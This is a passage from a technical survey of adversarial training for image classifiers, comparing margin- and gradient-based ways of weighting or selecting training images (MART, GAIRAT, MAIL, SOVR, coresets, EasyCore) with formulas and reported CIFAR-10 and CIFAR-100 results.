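The losses are equal because cross-entropy depends only on the true class's probability. But G has one strong competing class, while H has two weaker ones. If the model is equally sensitive around both images, G is about a quarter as far from the decision boundary as H.

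Loss and margin can also rank images in opposite orders. An image with probabilities of 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28 has a loss of 0.821, which is higher than G's, but its probability margin is 0.16, more than three times G's.

With two classes, the loss determines both the logit margin and the probability margin, so the loss and the margins can't disagree. With ten classes, a loss below 0.693 means the true class has more than half of the probability, so the prediction is correct. A loss above 2.303 means the true class has less than a tenth, so another class must have a higher probability and the prediction is wrong. Between these values, the prediction can be either right or wrong.

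### MART and misclassified examples

MART, or misclassification-aware adversarial training, dates from 2020 and treats images that the model misclassifies without an attack as more important. In the form that Kanai and colleagues give, its loss for an image x with attacked copy x′ is

−log p_y(x′) − log(1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x′)) + λ · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL(p(x), p(x′))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the attack changes the model's probabilities. MART multiplies it by one minus the true class's probability on the clean image, so an image with a clean probability of 0.2 gets a factor of 0.8, and one with 0.95 gets 0.05. Despite the method's name, this factor doesn't depend on whether the prediction is wrong, so an image with a clean probability of 0.45 gets 0.55 either way.

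The term for the strongest wrong class makes MART's loss sensitive to the margin. If the probabilities of G and H are those of their attacked copies, this term adds 0.51 to G's loss and 0.32 to H's, so MART penalises G more.

Evidence that MART improves robustness is mixed. Kanai and colleagues tested an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and measured 46.9% accuracy with MART and 48.0% with plain adversarial training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, measured 48.4% with MART and 44.9% with plain training. The two sets of results differ by 1.5 points for MART and 3.1 points for plain training, so most of the disagreement comes from the baseline.

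### GAIRAT and the number of attack steps

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) introduces GAIRAT, which uses an attack to estimate each image's distance to the decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues found that networks large enough to fit every clean training image still fail on many attacked ones after 100 epochs. They conclude that a network's capacity is limited and should go to images near the boundary, which they call "attackable". As training progresses, more images become "guarded", meaning that the attack can't fool the model on them. Zhang and colleagues think these guarded images can dominate the updates and cause robust overfitting.

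They also make the argument about blocking, which they call the "blocking effect", so the name has a precedent. They say a model trained on worst-case examples "learns to prevent generating large-loss adversarial data", so they rank images by the number of attack steps instead of by loss. Their experiments compare weighted with unweighted training, which doesn't directly test whether blocking causes any difference.

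GAIRAT counts the PGD steps before which the model still classifies the image correctly. With κ for this count and K for the total number of steps, the weight is

w = (1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))) / 2

The constant λ controls how quickly the weight falls. Zhang and colleagues use −1 in one set of experiments, while Kanai and colleagues use 3 in theirs. With ten steps, the weights are:

| Steps κ | Weight with λ = −1 | Weight with λ = 3 |
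|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9997 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.119 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.000006 | 0.018 |

GAIRAT then rescales the weights within each batch, so only their ratios matter. An image that the model misclassifies without an attack counts more than 160,000 times as much as a guarded one when λ = −1, and 56 times as much when λ = 3. In both cases, the weights are equal for an initial period because the decision boundary means little early in training.

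Zhang and colleagues approximate the distance to the boundary as κ times the step size, but this can only work for the first few steps. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel value can reach the edge of the budget in four steps, and the attack never goes beyond it. An image with κ = 9 therefore isn't 18/255 from the boundary. After the fourth step, κ mostly reflects how long PGD takes to find a direction that leads to misclassification.

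The count κ also reaches its maximum for every guarded image, so it can't rank the images that blocking has made safe. Image C, one of several hundred similar cats, and image D, the only photograph of an unusual breed, would both get κ = 10 and almost no weight. Their losses were equal too, so κ does no better than loss on the example that made blocking a concern.

### GAIRAT's gains under other attacks

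GAIRAT looked very successful under PGD. With a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured 57.81% robust accuracy for GAIRAT and 51.96% for plain adversarial training at the best point in training, and 53.76% and 46.73% at the end. GAIRAT's clean accuracy was about one point lower at both points.

The advantage disappeared under the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack on the logit gap, as it did in Kanai and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues report in an appendix that both methods fell to around 40% accuracy with an 18-layer network. They attribute this to training on PGD examples and testing on another attack. But in Wang and colleagues' tests, switching from PGD to CW raised the plain model's accuracy from 48.91% to 51.61% but lowered GAIRAT's from 54.81% to 39.86%.

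In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) kept PGD but multiplied the logits by 10 while computing the attack. GAIRAT's accuracy fell from 53.76% to 43.89%, below the 46.73% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for plain training. Against plain training, the attack was strongest with the logits at their ordinary scale. Adding more PGD steps, the usual check for a weak attack, had barely changed GAIRAT's accuracy, so that check would have missed the problem.

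Attacking GAIRAT requires multiplying its logits, whereas the overconfident defence that Croce and Hein broke required dividing them. This is probably because GAIRAT's logits are close together and several wrong classes influence the cross-entropy gradient. For image G, the strongest wrong class has 2.7 times as much weight in the gradient as the other one, and about 18,000 times as much after the logits are multiplied by 10. The attack then pushes almost entirely towards the strongest wrong class, much as CW does.

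On harder datasets, GAIRAT did worse even under ordinary PGD. Wang and colleagues measured 25.74% on CIFAR-100, compared with 28.69% for plain training.

### MAIL and probability margins

Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to the step count. In their example, 50 steps of PGD never fooled the model on one image because the loss stopped rising at step 14, but a version of the attack with momentum and adjustable steps succeeded at step 15. An image can therefore look guarded only because one attack stalled. The count also takes few values, and they found that some images at the maximum of 10 were still vulnerable. One reason may be that GAIRAT checks the prediction before each step, so an image that is first misclassified after the tenth step also has κ = 10.

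Their method, MAIL, replaces the count with the probability margin, usually of the attacked image:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(γ(probability margin − β)))

The constant γ sets how sharply the weight falls, and β is the margin at which it equals one half. For plain adversarial training, Wang and colleagues use γ = 10 and β = −0.5. For TRADES, where the weights apply only to the penalty on changed predictions, they use γ = 2 and β = 0. If the probabilities of G and H come from attacked images, their weights before rescaling are:

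| Setting | Weight of G | Weight of H | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 0.0041 | 0.0012 | 3.5 |
| TRADES | 0.475 | 0.413 | 1.15 |

MAIL therefore distinguishes two images that have the same loss. But in plain training, both weights are tiny compared with those of images that the model confidently misclassifies. The cat photograph labelled "dog" has a probability margin of −0.93 even before an attack, which gives it a weight of 0.99, about 240 times G's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MAIL can lead a model to fit wrong labels, so the margin is no better than the loss in this respect.

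To compare the two measures, Wang and colleagues added each to three training methods. The accuracies of 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, in percent, were:

| Training method | No weights | Weights from step count | Weights from probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 44.90 | 36.32 | 44.10 |
| MART | 48.40 | 46.00 | 47.20 |
| TRADES | 48.10 | 44.40 | 50.60 |

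Probability margins did better than step counts every time, by almost eight points in plain training, but they improved on unweighted training only with TRADES. GAIRAT and MAIL also use different formulas to turn their measures into weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rankings.

A further test with TRADES suggests that the fine detail of the ranking hardly matters. Wang and colleagues replaced the smooth formula with just two weights, 0.8 for images below a threshold margin and 0.2 for those above it. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.30%, against 50.60% with the smooth formula. Another rule gave zero weight to all images below the threshold, and accuracy was only 43.40%. Low-margin images were therefore useful as a group in this setting, though this rule ignored many more of them than the tenth that Lee and colleagues removed. Using logit margins instead of probability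 margins gave 49.20%, still better than unweighted TRADES.

### Vulnerability-aware reweighting

MAIL usually looks only at the attacked image. Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, combine the clean and attacked predictions:

w = α · exp(−γ · p_y(x)) · KL(p(x), p(x′)) + β

The exponential factor is large when the model gives the true class a low probability on the clean image. The KL factor is large when the attack changes the prediction a lot. The constant β keeps every weight above a minimum.

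Examples A and B show how the factors can cancel out. Both have an adversarial loss of 0.693, but A's clean probability is 0.98 and B's is 0.62. The attack changes A's prediction far more (a KL of 0.60, compared with 0.03 for B), but B's exponential factor is about 36 times as large. With the constants that Fakorede and colleagues use for plain adversarial training, A's weight is 0.0072 and B's is 0.0074. The formula gives almost the same weight to a sensitive image and one with a small clean margin, even though its inputs distinguish them.

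Fakorede and colleagues also tested the factors separately. The accuracies of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, in percent, were:

| Weights | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.58 | 51.75 | 47.92 |
| Exponential factor only | 54.50 | 49.61 | 45.48 |
| KL factor only | 51.17 | 51.90 | 47.95 |
| Full formula | 56.42 | 52.18 | 48.21 |

With only the exponential factor, accuracy rises under PGD but drops under stronger attacks, as it does with GAIRAT. The full formula avoids this drop, but its gain under AutoAttack is no larger than the variation between runs. The differences are similarly small with a wide network and on CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

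The gain with TRADES was larger, from 48.32% to 51.03% under AutoAttack, but part of it may be unrelated to ranking images. In this version, β is 1.6 and the robustness penalty has a multiplier of 5, so every image's penalty has a weight of at least 8, compared with 4 in the unweighted TRADES model. MAIL had already reached 50.60% with TRADES in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

### Changing the budget instead of the weight

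Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) gives each image its own perturbation budget instead of its own weight. Ding and colleagues prove that when the budget is fixed and the loss is the logit gap, training directly increases an image's input-space margin only if the budget equals that margin. With a smaller budget, training raises a lower bound on the margin, but with a larger one it raises only an upper bound, and the margin can shrink.

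MMA is therefore designed to perturb each image just enough to reach the boundary. It runs PGD, then searches along the direction PGD found until the true class's probability falls to one half. It omits the adversarial term for images whose margin already exceeds a threshold, and it does not attack images that the model misclassifies. Ding and colleagues also add a clean loss for all images, because without it the loss became so flat that it was hard to find the boundary with PGD.

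At the end of the search, nearly every attacked image has a loss of 0.693, whatever its margin. The images can therefore be ranked by the length of the perturbation, but not by their loss.

To see whether MMA helps images with small margins, Ding and colleagues estimated the ℓ2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. The margin was below 0.05 for 37.8% of them after training with a fixed budget of 2.5, and for 20.4% after MMA. Fixed-budget training had given some images margins well above 2.5 while leaving many close to the boundary. Ding and colleagues also checked MMA with SPSA on 100 test images, but this didn't reveal its weakness under AutoAttack.

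Budgets can also depend on how easily an attack succeeds. Friendly adversarial training (FAT) stops the attack once it fools the model, or a few steps later, so vulnerable images get milder perturbations. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, FAT raised clean accuracy from 84.86% to 87.97% and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.90% to 43.90%. The older method that Liu and colleagues examined also gave hard images smaller budgets.

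Weighting and budgeting can therefore favour opposite images. If PGD fools the model in one step, GAIRAT gives the image nearly the largest possible weight, while MMA and FAT give it one of the weakest attacks. Margins alone don't determine which is right. A method could just as well give vulnerable images the largest budgets because the model needs the most practice on them. Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches by giving FAT's mildly perturbed images GAIRAT's large weights. Clean accuracy was 88.59% and accuracy under PGD was 56.21%, both higher than for plain adversarial training. But GAIRAT alone had also looked successful when tested with PGD.

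### What reweighting does to margins

Kanai and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures in the logit margins of attacked CIFAR-10 training images. After plain adversarial training, the margins formed two groups, one near zero and the other well above it. After GAIRAT, MAIL or MMA, there was a single sharp peak near zero. Kanai and colleagues conclude that these methods lower the margins of the less important images without raising those of the important ones. (The large logit gradients described earlier reduce robustness further.)

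The comparison below includes two methods that avoided the collapse. EWAT adds a weight based on the entropy of the prediction to a constant weight of 1, and SOVR is Kanai and colleagues' own method. The margins are averages at the end of training, and the accuracies are for test images under AutoAttack, in percent:

| Training method | Average logit margin | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 3.66 | 48.0 |
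| MART | 3.46 | 46.9 |
| EWAT | 2.25 | 48.2 |
| GAIRAT | 0.26 | 37.7 |
| MAIL | 0.03 | 39.6 |
| MMA | −0.56 | 37.2 |
| SOVR | 4.34 | 49.4 |

The three methods with average margins near or below zero are also the three least robust. But a larger average margin doesn't always mean more robustness. EWAT has a much smaller average margin than plain training but is about as robust, and on SVHN it has a larger average margin than SOVR but is less robust. The histograms compare whole training sets and don't track individual images, so they are only indirect evidence about which images lost their margins. Kanai and colleagues also report running MAIL with β = 0.5 instead of −0.5. Unless their code defines β with the opposite sign, they tested a much gentler weighting than Wang and colleagues did.

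A simplified problem helps explain why weighting works so poorly. Kanai and colleagues let gradient descent move an image's logits directly, starting from zero. With ten classes, the logit margin after a long training time t is about log(10wt), where w is the image's weight. The margin grows only logarithmically with w, so extra weight increases it little.

Suppose 40 images in a batch of 100 have κ = 0 and the other 60 have κ = 10. With λ = 3, GAIRAT's weights after rescaling are about 2.43 and 0.044. The formula then gives the 40 vulnerable images a logit margin 0.9 larger than under equal weights, and the 60 guarded images a margin 3.1 smaller. Real networks are more complicated because GAIRAT starts with equal weights and updates for one image affect others. A guarded image whose margin shrinks also becomes vulnerable and regains weight. This could keep all the images close to the boundary,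 which would produce the single peak.

### A different loss for low-margin images

Instead of increasing the weight of low-margin images, Kanai and colleagues change their loss function. The one-vs-the-rest loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

−z_y + Σₖ log(1 + exp(zₖ))

In the simplified problem, this loss eventually produces a logit margin twice as large as cross-entropy does, whatever the weights. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the measured ratio was 1.87.

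SOVR (switching one-vs-the-rest) applies the one-vs-the-rest loss to the images with the smallest logit margins in each batch and cross-entropy to the others. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, Kanai and colleagues applied the one-vs-the-rest loss to 40% of the images and gave it a weight of 0.4. Applying it to all the images made the margins even larger but also widened the gap between training and test accuracy.

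SOVR's accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent, was higher than that of plain adversarial training in all four settings:

| Dataset and network | Plain adversarial training | SOVR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 51.9 | 53.1 |
| SVHN, 18-layer | 45.6 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 18-layer | 23.7 | 24.3 |

Under 100-step PGD, by contrast, the 18-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 52.5% to 50.9%, so SOVR's gain doesn't come from making PGD fail. SOVR also helped in stronger training setups. When training included a million generated images, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 59.3% to 60.9%.

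The theorem is a better explanation of why large margins keep growing than of why SOVR helps images with small margins. In the simplified problem with ten classes, cross-entropy and the one-vs-the-rest loss increase a margin of zero equally fast. The one-vs-the-rest loss has a large advantage only at larger margins, such as a margin of 8, which it increases about eleven times as fast. With the weight of 0.4 that SOVR uses, the one-vs-the-rest loss is slower than cross-entropy until the margin reaches about 5.

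### A wrong ranking or a wrong use of it

A margin-based method can fail by picking the wrong images or by training badly on the right ones, and GAIRAT seems to do both. A high step count can mean that the attack got stuck rather than that the image is safe, and replacing the step count with the probability margin recovered much of the lost robustness. But a better ranking wasn't enough, because MAIL still did slightly worse than unweighted training except with TRADES.

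There is good evidence that how a method uses the ranking matters. Kanai and colleagues' version of GAIRAT collapsed under AutoAttack even with the milder weights, while EWAT, which never gives an image less than its ordinary weight before the final averaging, did not. Fakorede and colleagues likewise suspect that earlier methods reduced the influence of less vulnerable images too much. SOVR uses a simple margin ranking and still improves robustness, because it changes the loss on low-margin images and keeps ordinary cross-entropy for the other images.

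The ranking may still be wrong if importance means effect on final robust accuracy. An image with a low margin may be one that the model is about to learn, one it can only memorise, or one with the wrong label. GAIRAT and MAIL give their largest weights to images on the wrong side of the boundary, including those far beyond it. Zhang and colleagues mention that such outliers might be better discarded, but they keep them. MMA doesn't attack misclassified images at all, so methods based on margins disagree about how to treat them.

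Applying the one-vs-the-rest loss to a random 40% of each batch would help to separate the two faults. If this worked as well as applying it to the lowest-margin images, SOVR's gain would come from the loss function and would be little evidence of which images matter. If it worked clearly worse, the margin ranking would be useful, and the failures of GAIRAT and MAIL would be due more to how they use it. A third version could choose low-margin images but leave out those with the highest average loss over training, to test whether images that a network can only memorise make the method perform worse.

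## Gradient measures of importance

Gradients measure how much an image changes the model during training more directly than margins do, since a margin only measures how close the image is to being misclassified. Researchers use several different gradients to rank images. Some methods keep the images with large gradients, and others discard them.

### Length, sensitivity and agreement

The length of the parameter gradient, ‖∇_θ L‖, is how far an image moves the weights in one update, apart from the learning rate. The length of the input gradient, ‖∇ₓL‖, is how quickly the loss rises when an attacker starts to change the image. Agreement is whether the image moves the weights in the same direction as the rest of the dataset. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

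agreement = (g · ḡ) / (‖g‖ ‖ḡ‖)

Here g is the image's parameter gradient and ḡ is the average parameter gradient over the dataset. Agreement is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Length and agreement together determine how a step on one image affects the others. A small step of size η along −g changes the average loss by about

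−η · ‖g‖ · ‖ḡ‖ · agreement

Suppose one image has a gradient of length 2 and an agreement of −0.1, while another has a gradient of length 0.5 and an agreement of 0.6. A step on the first image moves the weights four times as far as a step on the second, but it raises the average loss, while a step on the second lowers it.

### The gradient of the last layer

Computing the full parameter gradient of every image separately is slow, so most methods use only the last layer, where the gradient has a simple form. Let h be the vector of features that the rest of the network passes to the last layer, and W the matrix of that layer's weights. The logits are z = Wh, leaving out the bias term, and the derivative of the loss with respect to them is the prediction error p − e_y. Here p is the vector of predicted probabilities and e_y is the one-hot label, with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Each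 weight W_kj multiplies feature hⱼ and adds the result to logit k, so the derivative with respect to that weight is entry k of p − e_y times hⱼ. Squaring all these products, adding them up and taking the square root gives

‖∇_W L‖ = ‖p − e_y‖ · ‖h‖

Like the error signal 1 − p_y, the length ‖p − e_y‖ levels off at high losses, and it cannot exceed √2, or 1.414. With two classes it equals √2(1 − p_y):

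| Probability of the true class | Loss | ‖p − e_y‖ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.707 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.400 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 1.414 |

The loss doubles between the last two rows, but the length of the gradient grows by only 1% if h stays the same. Weighting by loss would give the last image twice the weight of the one above it, while weighting by gradient length would give them almost the same weight.

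With more than two classes, the gradient also depends on how the model spreads its probability over the wrong classes. If a ten-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.01, the length ‖p − e_y‖ is 1.400 when one wrong class has all the rest and 1.044 when the nine wrong classes share it equally. An image with a true-class probability of 0.1 and one wrong class that has all the rest has a length of 1.273, so it can have a larger gradient than an image with twice its loss. Images G and H, which have equal losses but different margins, differ less, with lengths of 0.70 and 0.67.

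Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018), in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, extended the idea to the whole network. Because the error p − e_y passes backwards through every layer, they could prove that the length of the full gradient is at most a constant times the length of the last layer's error. The constant covers the worst case over all layers and images. They argue that using one constant loses little accuracy, because standard initialisation and normalisation make the other factors in the gradient's length similar across images.

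To test this, they trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-100. At regular intervals during training, they compared three ways of choosing images from a random 1,024. The ideal was to choose images with probability proportional to the full gradient's length, which makes small-batch updates least noisy. Probabilities based on the last-layer bound were close to the ideal, with a total squared error of 0.002 over 16,384 points. Probabilities based on loss had an error of 0.017 and tracked the gradient only where it was very small. Early in training, choosing high-loss images made the updates noisier.

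The relationship between loss and gradient size also depends on the kind of network. *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017) found that examples with large gradients had high losses in all its experiments, but some high-loss examples in a language dataset had very small gradients. The network used on that dataset was recurrent, and its units can be so saturated that small changes to the weights hardly affect them, even when their output is wrong.

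### Keeping the largest gradients in ordinary training

*Are All Training Examples Created Equal?* (Vodrahalli, Li and Malik, 2018) was an early test of gradient length as a measure of importance, and its results were discouraging on most datasets. The study trained a network on all the images, measured the length of each image's gradient at the end, and retrained from scratch on the images with the largest gradients. On MNIST this beat random selection once the subset contained at least 3% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, random selection could do as well or better, and on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet it was usually better.

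Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest two reasons. The images with the largest gradients may be outliers, and they come disproportionately from certain classes; in CIFAR-10, many were cats and dogs. The ranking also depended on the network. A linear classifier's largest gradients came from images with white backgrounds, while a small convolutional network's often came from pictures of distant birds. Sampling images with probabilities proportional to their gradients reduced these problems, but it did so by making the selection more like random sampling.

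They select the images with the longest gradients because the length of a batch's total gradient is at most the sum of the individual lengths. They argue that this limit is unlikely to be loose because gradients in a large network are nearly perpendicular. But perpendicular gradients make the limit loose, since 100 of them with length 1 have a total of length 10, far below the limit of 100. The total's length and the sum did rise together across random batches of ImageNet, which supports using the sum to compare batches but doesn't show that training on images with long gradients improves the final model.

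*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* had more success by measuring earlier and averaging over ten training runs. It proves that if an image is removed from an update, the rate at which the loss on any other image falls changes by at most a constant times the removed image's gradient length. An image with a small gradient therefore has little influence on that update. An image with a large gradient may also have little influence, because large gradients can cancel each other. Scores based on the prediction error after a few epochs made it possible to discard half of CIFAR-10 and slightly improve test accuracy. At extreme levels of pruning, accuracy dropped sharply, and the best small subsets left out the highest-scoring images.

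The original version of the paper claimed that gradient lengths could identify important images before any training. *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023) found that scores computed before training were no better than random selection, although those computed after a few epochs held up. The corrected version of the original paper attributes the mistake to a software bug.

Vodrahalli and colleagues measured gradients too late, at the end of training. By then the network has fitted most CIFAR-10 images, and they found that gradients on CIFAR-10 were closer together than on MNIST. An image that the network learned a great deal from in the first few epochs may have almost no gradient left. This probably partly explains why the studies' results differ, though they also used different networks and subset sizes.

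### How an attack amplifies gradients

All these experiments used unperturbed images. An attack enlarges some gradients more than others. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clarifying the Behavior and the Difficulty of Adversarial Training* that it tends to exponentially amplify the influence of images with large input gradients. They derive this in an earlier paper, *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* (Cheng, Xin and colleagues, 2022).

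The attack in the derivation takes many tiny steps along the input gradient without reducing it to its signs, and there is no limit on the total perturbation. The network is nearly linear around the image, and there are two classes. Each step lowers the margin, which increases the error signal 1 − p_y. A larger error signal makes the input gradient longer, so the next step is bigger. Like a debt with compound interest, the error signal grows in proportion to its own size. By the end of the attack it has grown by a factor of about

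exp( β · p_y(1 − p_y) · ‖∇ₓm‖² )

Here β is the step size times the number of steps, p_y is the true class's probability on the clean image, and m is the logit margin. The factor p_y(1 − p_y) is largest when p_y = 1/2. An image gains the most influence when p_y is near 1/2 and the model is sensitive to changes in the image.

This exponential growth can't continue for long, because an error signal can never exceed 1. If p_y = 0.9, the error signal starts at 0.1, and with β‖∇ₓm‖² = 30 the formula multiplies it by 14.9 to give 1.49. The formula describes the start of an attack on an image that the model still classifies correctly, but it is of little use for images that are already far on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

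Practical attacks also normalise each step, and PGD limits the total perturbation. Cheng and colleagues approximate the normalisation and find that it reduces the imbalance between images. Their exponent then contains (1 − p_y)(2p_y − 1) instead of p_y(1 − p_y). The new term is zero at probabilities of 0.5 and 1 and highest at 0.75, so the attack most amplifies images that the model classifies correctly with moderate confidence. The theorem by Lee and colleagues for a bounded attack on a linear model likewise predicts that the gap between hard and easy images widens only up to a point.

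A bounded attack can amplify error signals very unevenly, as examples A and B show. Both have the same adversarial loss, but the attack raises A's error signal from 0.018 to 0.5, a factor of 28, because the model is very sensitive around A. It raises B's from 0.38 to 0.5, a factor of 1.3. B would dominate the update on clean images, but under attack the two error signals are equal.

Small-scale experiments support the theory. Across sixteen networks trained on MNIST, the predicted effect of the attack on the update differed from the measured effect by 9.7% on average. In two larger networks, images with large exponents had more influence on the update, and the average effect of the attack pointed in much the same direction as these images' individual effects. A few images therefore seem to determine much of what adversarial training adds to ordinary training. Cheng and colleagues think this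 makes the weights oscillate and makes the network more likely to overfit hard images. They didn't remove these images and retrain, so their results show the images' influence on an update but not on final robust accuracy.

### Matching the gradient of the whole dataset

If a few images determine the direction of the update, training on those images alone might be enough. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, look for a coreset, a small weighted subset that can stand in for the full dataset. They first set out the method in *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond* (2021). The aim is to choose the subset S and the weights γⱼ that minimise

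‖ Σ over all i of gᵢ − Σ over j in S of γⱼgⱼ ‖

where gᵢ is the parameter gradient of image i after an attack. This combines length and agreement. Leaving out an image with a large gradient creates a large error unless other images can replace it. If 300 images have nearly identical gradients, one of them with a weight of 300 can replace the whole group.

Finding the best subset exactly is impractical, so Dolatabadi and colleagues use two existing approximations. CRAIG chooses representative images so that every image has a gradient similar to that of a representative, and weights each representative by the number of images it stands for. GradMatch repeatedly adds the image that most reduces the remaining error, then recalculates all the weights.

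The theoretical case for matching is a bound on the training loss. After T steps of gradient descent on the coreset, if the loss is convex,

lowest loss reached − lowest possible loss ≤ Δσ/√T + Δ · (average matching error)

Here Δ limits how far the weights can be from the best weights, and σ is the steepest slope of the loss. The first term shrinks with more training, but the second shrinks only if the coreset matches the full gradient well. Real networks are not convex, and the bound doesn't cover robustness on test images.

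In practice, the network first trains on all the images for a while. The method then attacks the whole dataset, computes last-layer gradients, selects a coreset, and trains on it for several epochs before selecting again. On CIFAR-10, with half of the data in the coreset, GradMatch gave these results, with accuracies in percent:

| Setting | Clean, all data | Clean, coreset | Robust, all data | Robust, coreset | Minutes, all data | Minutes, coreset |
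|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer, PGD | 83.14 | 80.67 | 41.39 | 45.23 | 293 | 148 |
| 18-layer, TRADES | 85.41 | 83.07 | 44.19 | 41.52 | 344 | 179 |
| Wide, PGD | 86.25 | 83.47 | 45.49 | 42.16 | 2,713 | 1,364 |
| Wide, TRADES | 86.75 | 84.54 | 45.08 | 47.83 | 2,060 | 1,032 |
| Wide, PGD, half the epochs | 86.79 | 84.28 | 48.86 | 48.98 | 1,024 | 523 |

The coreset halves the training time and lowers clean accuracy by two to three points. Robust accuracy rose by roughly three points in two of the full-length runs and fell by roughly three points in two others.

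Robust overfitting may explain much of this. Trained with PGD on all the data, the wide network was 3.4 points more robust after half as many epochs, so the full-length runs had probably continued past their best point. In the shorter runs, networks trained on the coreset and on the full dataset were equally robust. The shorter run on all the data was also faster than the full-length run on the coreset and produced a more robust network.

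These results provide less evidence about individual images than the objective suggests. To save time, Dolatabadi and colleagues selected whole batches instead of single images, so a useful image could be left out because of the others in its batch. The network also trained on every image at first, so it had already learned from those the method later dropped. However, Dolatabadi and colleagues report that GradMatch led to lower robust error than random selection at every coreset size they tried with TRADES, which is better evidence that the gradients carry useful information.

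### Keeping the smallest input gradients

*The Easy Path to Robustness* takes the opposite approach. Its method, EasyCore, trains one network on the full dataset and measures each image's input gradient in every epoch. The score is the average over N epochs:

average input gradient norm = (1/N) · Σ over epochs of ‖∇ₓL‖

EasyCore then keeps a chosen fraction of the images, those with the lowest scores, and trains a new network on this fixed subset from the start. According to the paper, high-scoring images force the network to learn a more curved decision boundary, which is easier to attack.

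In the adversarial training experiments, an 18-layer network trained with TRADES at a budget of 8/255. The paper compared EasyCore with random selection and with CRAIG, which selected a new coreset every 20 epochs. The accuracies under 20-step PGD, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Share kept | EasyCore | Random | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 28.41 | 23.83 | 30.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 38.71 | 36.27 | 40.26 |
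| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 44.50 | 42.46 | 44.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 48.01 | 46.27 | 45.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 11.94 | 7.04 | 7.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 19.90 | 14.05 | 12.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 23.52 | 19.15 | 15.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 25.53 | 22.40 | 17.51 |

EasyCore beat random selection in every row. With 60% of CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was also higher (79.45% versus 78.07%). Gradient matching did better than EasyCore with small subsets of CIFAR-10 but much worse on CIFAR-100, where it was usually worse than random selection. The comparison omits the initial training on all the images, which Dolatabadi and colleagues consider important, so it is somewhat unfair to gradient matching.

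EasyCore's advantage on CIFAR-100 more likely comes from which images it keeps than from keeping them permanently. The paper suggests that the fixed selection helps because repeated selection lets hard images back in. But in its own tests, gradient matching was less robust with a single selection than with repeated selection at all four sizes on both datasets.

There are other reasons for caution. The experiments don't include a network trained on the full dataset, so they show that easy images are better than random ones when data is limited, not that hard images do harm. The accuracies are for PGD, not AutoAttack. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, EasyCore beat random selection with 5% or 20% of the images but did worse with 40%, reaching 51.66% compared with 52.76%.

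EasyCore also improved robustness without adversarial training, but only against very small perturbations (a budget of 8/2550, a tenth of the usual one). With 60% of CIFAR-10, EasyCore had 56.11% accuracy under attack, compared with 49.51% for random selection, but its clean accuracy was 3.7 points lower. With 20% of the data, random selection was more robust even at that budget.

### Why one method keeps what the other discards

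One of the two approaches uses parameter gradients and the other uses input gradients. This difference only partly reconciles them, because both kinds of gradient contain the prediction error, p − e_y. The last layer's parameter gradient is this error times the features, and the input gradient is the error times the derivatives of the logits with respect to the input. An image that the model gets badly wrong therefore tends to have large gradients of both kinds.

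The prediction error also makes EasyCore's score an imperfect measure of sensitivity. Before an attack, the model is eight times as sensitive around A as around B, but its prediction error is 21 times as large on B as on A. B's input gradient is therefore about 2.6 times as long as A's, and EasyCore would score B as the harder image at that moment. Averaged over training, the score probably reflects how long the network takes to learn an image at least as much as how easily an attack can change the prediction.

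The methods have different aims, which explains more of the disagreement. Gradient matching is meant to reproduce the updates that the full dataset would give. If some images lead to memorisation and robust overfitting, a perfect match reproduces those effects too. EasyCore removes those images to change the course of training. A large gradient can therefore be a good reason to keep an image in gradient matching and to discard it in EasyCore.

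An image's usefulness also depends on the perturbation budget. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* kept high-error images to preserve clean accuracy in ordinary training. Lee and colleagues found that the hardest images are useful in ordinary training, but nearly useless on their own at a budget of 8/255. A score that identifies useful images in ordinary training can therefore identify images that the network mostly memorises in adversarial training.

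But not all hard images are harmful. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, removing hard images helped most when about 20% of the dataset was removed. EasyCore removes at least 40%, so it also discards useful images. Its results suggest that easy images are better to keep when most of the dataset must be removed, which is a weaker claim than saying that large gradients are bad.

### What blocking does to gradients

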